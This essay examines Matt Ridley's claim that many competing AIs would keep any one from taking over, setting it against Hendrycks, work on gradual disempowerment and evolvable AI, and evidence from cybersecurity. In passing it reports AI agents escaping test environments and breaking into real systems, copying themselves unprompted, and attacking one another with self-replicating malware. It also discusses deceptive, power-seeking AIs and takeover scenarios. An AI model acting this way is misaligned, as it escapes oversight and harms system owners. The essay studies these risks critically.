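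Knowing how to do laboratory work is different from doing it, and the best experiment on doing it found that AI had little effect. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. About 5 per cent of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of the others, but the difference was not significant. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, so AI may have a modest benefit that a trial of this size could easily miss when so few people finish. The models were also more than a year old by late 2026.

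Developers have become more cautious as their models have improved. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which covers existing weapons but not new ones. This was the company's decision about its own model, and it does not show how many more people could now build a weapon.

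Sceptics can point out that nobody has yet carried out a mass biological attack with AI's help. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes the evidence for the gravest warnings as limited. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, the defence analyst Al Mauroni cites two specialists who think the field worries too much about a lone terrorist making a virus and neglects states and organised groups. Even experts who try to make a virus more dangerous may get mixed results. Gounder notes that in the bird flu experiments that alarmed people in 2012, the altered virus spread through the air between ferrets less well than pandemic flu does, and killed none of the animals that caught it that way.

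On this evidence, AI had not made biological attacks easy for beginners by mid-2025. There is much less evidence about trained people, whom Amodei also worries about and whom a government would employ.

Ridley is badly placed to dismiss the possibility that AI could help people make dangerous viruses. In *The peril of playing with viruses*, from December 2025, he was furious with a scientific journal for printing what he called a recipe for new infectious viruses, because rogue regimes and terrorists could read it. If a technical paper that few people can follow is a serious danger, a machine that can explain such papers to many more people should worry him too. An audience member at the NIH asked him about AI combined with synthetic biology, mentioning both bioterrorists and a superintelligence connected to an automated laboratory. Ridley said he was no expert, and replied that competing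 AIs would keep any one from taking over. That does not address the risk from bioterrorists, who need only an AI that follows their instructions.

### His reasons applied to AI

Several of Ridley's reasons for not leaving virology to virologists also apply to AI. Accidents happen even in good laboratories. Rivals push one another on, which he mocks in the imaginary proposal to a dictator with the line "if we don't do this research our enemies will". Opponents of an AI pause say much the same about China. Researchers insist they know what they are doing, but their careers depend on the work continuing. The people at risk also have no say. Ridley wrote in the December 2025 article that handling an infectious virus is "a matter for the entire human population", since everyone is in danger however far away they live. The same reasoning applies to the decision to build superintelligence, if it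 might kill everyone.

But these reasons concern who should decide once we know that something is dangerous, not whether it is dangerous. On that question, the record supports Ridley. Viruses have repeatedly escaped from laboratories, and we understand fairly well how a leak could start a pandemic, whereas no AI has ever taken over. We can reasonably give more weight to a danger with a record than to one inferred from arguments about future machines.

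Ridley's own experience suggests some caution about how much more weight to give the record of past leaks. In 2017 the astronomer Martin Rees bet the psychologist Steven Pinker $400 that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event beginning by the end of 2020. Ridley (2024), in *Wuhan wager*, admits that he would gladly have taken Pinker's side at the time. Most of the leaks on his list had already happened by then, and by his own account he had that record available. He now thinks that Rees, who reasoned from what the technology would soon allow, won the bet.

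Ridley also accepts that some dangers need checking before there is any record of them. At the NIH, he said the Los Alamos physicists were right to calculate, before the first nuclear test, whether the explosion would set fire to the atmosphere, because such unprecedented occasions call for "precautionary calculation". They could rely on physics they already understood, and nobody can yet do the same for superintelligence. Ridley might take that as a sign of how speculative the fear is, but he endorsed doing the calculation before the test.

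## The argument that many competing AIs will restrain one another

Ridley argued on the Rational Optimist Society's podcast and at the ARC conference that competing AIs would keep any one of them from taking over, and he summarised the argument for the NIH audience. It is his only argument that deals directly with superintelligence. He allows that AI may become very powerful and explains why he still doesn't expect it to take over.

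Accounts of the podcast and the talk give roughly these steps:

1. People who fear AI mostly imagine a single system that will rule everything unless somebody controls it.
2. The world is already full of agents that can harm us, including coronaviruses, computer viruses and great white sharks.
3. None of them takes over, because they all have to compete for the same resources.
4. AI will also arrive as many competing "species".
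5. No single AI will therefore dominate the rest, and if one becomes dangerous, people can "use an AI to catch an AI".

Only some of this is in Ridley's own words. The Rational Optimist Society article about the talk quotes him as expecting "a whole ecosystem of different species of AI", and McBride presents the line about catching an AI as Ridley's thesis. The first and third steps are paraphrased. The two accounts describe the third step similarly, so it is probably his. The article also makes a stronger claim, that we become safer the more AIs there are and the more fiercely they compete. None of the quotations makes that claim, and there is no known recording of the talk.

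### From networks to ecosystems

In 2015, Ridley already thought of machine intelligence as spread across many machines. In an essay for Edge that year, he argued that people came to dominate the world because they learned to exchange and specialise, not because their individual brains improved. Thousands of people contribute to making a pencil, and none of them could make one alone. Ridley thought AI had been disappointing when it ran on single machines, and that the internet was "the true machine intelligence".

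In the essay, Ridley discusses what machines might achieve by working together. He doesn't discuss whether they would restrain one another, and the essay gives some reason to doubt that they would protect us. He wrote that the Neanderthals had huge brains but stayed at the mercy of their environment "right to the end", while our networked ancestors went on to dominate the planet. No individual human was in charge of that, and people competed and fought throughout. Researchers still argue about how far our ancestors caused the Neanderthals' extinction. But on Ridley's account, a population can take over the world without any one member dominating the others.

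### What rivalry does in nature

Competition for resources is a poor explanation of why sharks and viruses have not beaten us. Sharks cannot leave the sea, and our immune systems stop most viruses. In McBride's summary, hostile agents fail "not because we defeat them", but we defeated smallpox through vaccination, making it the only human disease ever eradicated.

An AI could also be dangerous without taking over. Ridley considers the Covid pandemic a strong reason to restrict research on viruses, even though the coronavirus did not take over anything, so he presumably doesn't think a danger is tolerable just because it falls short of a takeover.

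Rivals sometimes fail to hold a species back, especially in a new habitat. The brown tree snake reached the island of Guam after the Second World War and wiped out most of its native forest birds. In Greenberg's podcast episode *Darwinian Demons* (2025), the entrepreneur Kristian Rönn describes predators that become so good at hunting that they kill all their prey and then starve. His simple computer simulations of predators and prey tended to end this way. He also says that algae or bacteria arguably caused four of six past mass extinctions by changing the climate. That count is high, because geologists usually blame volcanoes or an asteroid for several of them, but he is right that natural selection favours whatever spreads now, even if the result is ruinous later.

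Ridley could fairly answer that life has lasted about four billion years and no species has yet destroyed all the others. But most of the species that ever existed are gone, and a forest can be as crowded and competitive as before after one of its species disappears. We can't infer from the persistence of ecosystems whether humans would survive among many AIs.

### People as a third party

The first step of Ridley's argument accurately describes some of the best-known warnings, but AI-risk writers have also discussed scenarios with many competing AIs for years. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) two months before his organisation released the extinction statement. He thought it unlikely that one nearly all-powerful AI would escape from a laboratory and suddenly take control of the world. Like Ridley, he expected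 many AIs and used evolution to reason about them, but he reached almost the opposite conclusion.

Hendrycks starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. AIs can meet all three without anything like genes, because companies build different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever succeeds. Hendrycks imagines some companies telling their AIs not to break the law and others telling them not to get caught. The second group of AIs has more options, so it will generally do better, and other companies will feel pressure to follow. If this happens repeatedly, the AIs that spread most may be good at deceiving people, acquiring power and avoiding being switched off, even though nobody intended this.

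Hendrycks thinks competition is a cause of the danger, while Ridley expects it to protect people. They may both be partly right. Rivalry could stop one AI from ruling the others and still leave people worse off, much as competition between fishing fleets stops any one fleet from catching all the fish but doesn't protect the fish.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose out even if no AI tried to take over. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people. Pay for labour equals about 60 per cent of American GDP, and consumer spending about 70 per cent. Governments need people to pay taxes, fight and staff the administration. If AI could do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, companies that kept employing people would lose business to those that did not. A government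 funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. Eventually AI systems might outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, leaving some people unable to afford necessities.

Ridley relies on this same competition for resources in his third step. It limits each AI, but humans need the land and energy too, and might be the weakest competitors.

Ridley could reply, in line with his economics, that people can gain from trade even with someone who is better at everything. In his robots column he expected us to enjoy what the machines produced. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might stay comfortable for a while through share ownership, government redistribution or a basic income. But they worry that this comfort would depend on political decisions, and that the companies profiting most from AI would have ever more money to influence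 those decisions.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including the one from Kulveit and colleagues, for leaving out important mechanisms. For example, it objects that they assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people steadily lose power. This is a reasonable objection, since a society whose institutions were failing might struggle to keep building data centres. AI is used for such a small share of work so far that we can't yet tell which side is right.

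None of these works was a response to Ridley. Hendrycks and Kulveit's group were writing about AI in general, and both published before he is known to have made the ecosystem argument.

### How different the AIs would be

Having many AIs helps most if they differ, and Hendrycks makes the best case for this. Farmers plant several varieties of seed so that one disease cannot destroy the whole crop, and investors diversify for a similar reason. Likewise, a fault in one AI would do less damage if the others did not share it.

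But a million AI agents may be a million copies of one model. Suppose there are 100 AIs, and each has a 1 per cent chance of trying to seize power. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one tries is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent, but any AI that tries will probably face nearly all the others. If the AIs are identical copies that always act alike, the probability of an attempt is only 1 per cent, but all 100 take part, leaving none to resist. Real AIs would fall somewhere between these cases, and Ridley's argument works only if they are fairly close to the first.

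Populations usually become separate species because they stop interbreeding. AI companies, by contrast, hire from one another, train on much of the same text and imitate successful products. Hendrycks mentions web browsers, where Microsoft gave up on Internet Explorer and built its replacement on the same technology as Google's Chrome. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in early 2023 sometimes adopted a volatile and occasionally hostile personality called Sydney. People wrote about it online, and their accounts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in a model from Meta. The harm was small, but separately built AIs had ended up with the same fault. This is quite close to the runaway misinformation that alarmed Ridley in 2024.

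But copies do not always act together. In *AI-volution in our sudden, CAImbrian Explosion* (2026), the science fiction writer David Brin quotes a TechCrunch report on an Anthropic experiment. The researchers gave three Claude agents access to the same software project but incompatible instructions, and did not tell them about one another. The agents assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them and attacked them with increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware, in what Anthropic called a "turf war".

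This is some evidence for Ridley, because it shows that AIs can become rivals even when they are built alike. But it is poor evidence for his conclusion, because the agents got in one another's way by spreading malware through somebody else's project.

### Wild or domesticated

The philosopher Maarten Boudry is also sceptical of AI doom, but for a different reason. In his May 2026 Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, he argues that AI is more like a domestic animal than a wild one. People decide which AIs to copy and improve, and they can choose obedient ones, as breeders chose docile animals, so even a ruthless market need not produce selfish AIs. Boudry had already made this case against Hendrycks in a paper with the philosopher Simon Friederich.

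This may be the best answer to Hendrycks, but Ridley can't simply add it to his own case. Boudry is reassured because he thinks AI is not a wild ecosystem, while Ridley is reassured because he thinks it will be one. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs could be a grave danger if they reproduced by themselves and competed without human supervision. Ridley does not appear to have said whether his "species" would reproduce that way. If they would, Boudry's argument counts against him. If they would not, people are doing much of the restraining, and comparisons with sharks and viruses add little to his case.

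Boudry was responding to *Evolvable AI*, an April 2026 paper by two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry). The paper makes a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, where people control which AIs reproduce, and "ecosystem" scenarios, where they do not. Drawing on decades of experiments with evolving computer programs, it reports that ecosystems reliably produce cheating, parasitism and deception, even when the programs are very simple. This doesn't require intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an account of the paper from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates much cleverer animals.

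They are also less confident than Boudry about breeding. Farmers mostly selected animals for traits that did not make them harder to control, but AI companies are selecting for intelligence, which may make their systems better at deceiving people. Imperfect control makes this worse because the AIs that escape it are the ones that spread, just as antibiotics leave behind the bacteria that resist them. The three researchers therefore want absolute, centralised human control over AI reproduction, which Ridley would strongly dislike.

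Boudry replied that they overstate how close we are to such a situation. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. They admit that this is not yet evolution, but say it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. They also warn that testers can only observe how a complex AI behaves, so they may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. They compare our position with the time before Covid, when scientists already knew how a new virus might reach people and governments could have imposed stricter rules, which is much the same complaint Ridley makes about virology.

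The disagreement is partly about how great the current danger is, and nobody has a good way to measure that. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes testing whether an AI system, together with the software around it, has what it needs to evolve. Until someone runs such a test, the terms "wild" and "domesticated" mostly help describe what would have to go wrong.

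*Instrumental succession*, an article from August 2026, warns that comparing AIs to living things can mislead, because evolution shaped organisms to reproduce, whereas engineers built AIs. If so, neither Ridley's sharks nor Hendrycks's selfish AIs are a very good guide to what will happen.

### Using an AI to catch an AI

Ridley's slogan about using one AI to catch another is more practical than his comparison to an ecosystem, where nobody directs the predators. But the AI we use must be capable enough, do what we ask, and not side with the AI it is supposed to catch. AI-risk writers doubt that we know how to build a superintelligent AI like that, so Ridley assumes part of what is in dispute.

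Hendrycks nevertheless thinks something like this mutual restraint among AIs may be our best defence against a selfish AI. He points out that human groups often stop a would-be tyrant by banding together, and suggests AIs could do the same with our help. He calls this an "AI Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for the power that keeps order among people. He also finds it plausible that several AIs with different goals would be less dangerous than a single powerful one, which is much of what Ridley claims.

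But Hendrycks does not expect this arrangement to maintain itself. Developers would have to build ways for AIs to cooperate openly, preferably early. The arrangement would fail if one AI became stronger than all the rest combined, which is possible because wealth and power often become very unevenly distributed. AIs cooperating against us would be catastrophic. To prevent that, Hendrycks wants them to keep depending on people, as corals and the algae inside them depend on each other, though he admits that we may not have much to offer a very advanced AI.

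Rivalry between AIs might even bring forward a conflict with people. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) raises the possibility that one of two hostile AIs would move against people first, to get ahead of the other. It also conjectures, without proof, that peace would probably require every advanced AI to expect a loss from seizing power, because a single exception could destabilise the rest. This condition may be too strict, since human societies survive even though some of their members would gain from crime. But those societies rely on police and courts, not only on competition among their members.

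Brin, who comes closest to Ridley, thinks competition between AIs is the only conceivable way to reach a "soft landing", because modern societies partly tamed human predators by making them compete under rules. But he insists on well-defined incentives and accountability, and thinks we will get wolves instead of loyal dogs without them. Ridley could adopt this position without giving up much of his optimism, but he would have to accept that someone must design and enforce the rules, and he usually prefers to let order emerge by itself.

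### The evidence from cybersecurity

Computer viruses are among the examples given for Ridley's argument, but most computers are protected by human precautions rather than by rivalry between viruses. Programmers fix the flaws that viruses exploit, users install the fixes, and careful companies keep backups. Competition between criminals for victims does not make the victims safer.

These defences have never been complete. Hendrycks points out that the internet's designers did not plan for security and that decades of patches have still left gaps, so he wants developers to prepare for an AI Leviathan early. He also thinks AI could make attacks harder by strengthening computer defences, a more modest version of Ridley's slogan. But AI may not help both sides equally. A defender who finds a flaw still has to repair the software without breaking it and get users to install the update, while an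 attacker may need only one unfixed flaw.

The TechCrunch report that Brin quotes also mentions several incidents in which AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI escaped from their test environments during cybersecurity evaluations and broke into real systems. So the barriers people build sometimes fail, even at leading laboratories. But a list of break-ins leaves out the attempts that failed, and it can't show whether attackers or defenders are gaining overall.

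We cannot extend this very far towards superintelligence. Defenders may do well as long as their AI is about as good as the attacker's, but a superintelligence might invent new kinds of attack, and an AI able to catch it would have to be nearly as capable and still on our side. Defenders also learn a lot from successful attacks, because a company can usually restore its systems and do better next time. We might not be able to do that after losing control of a superintelligence.
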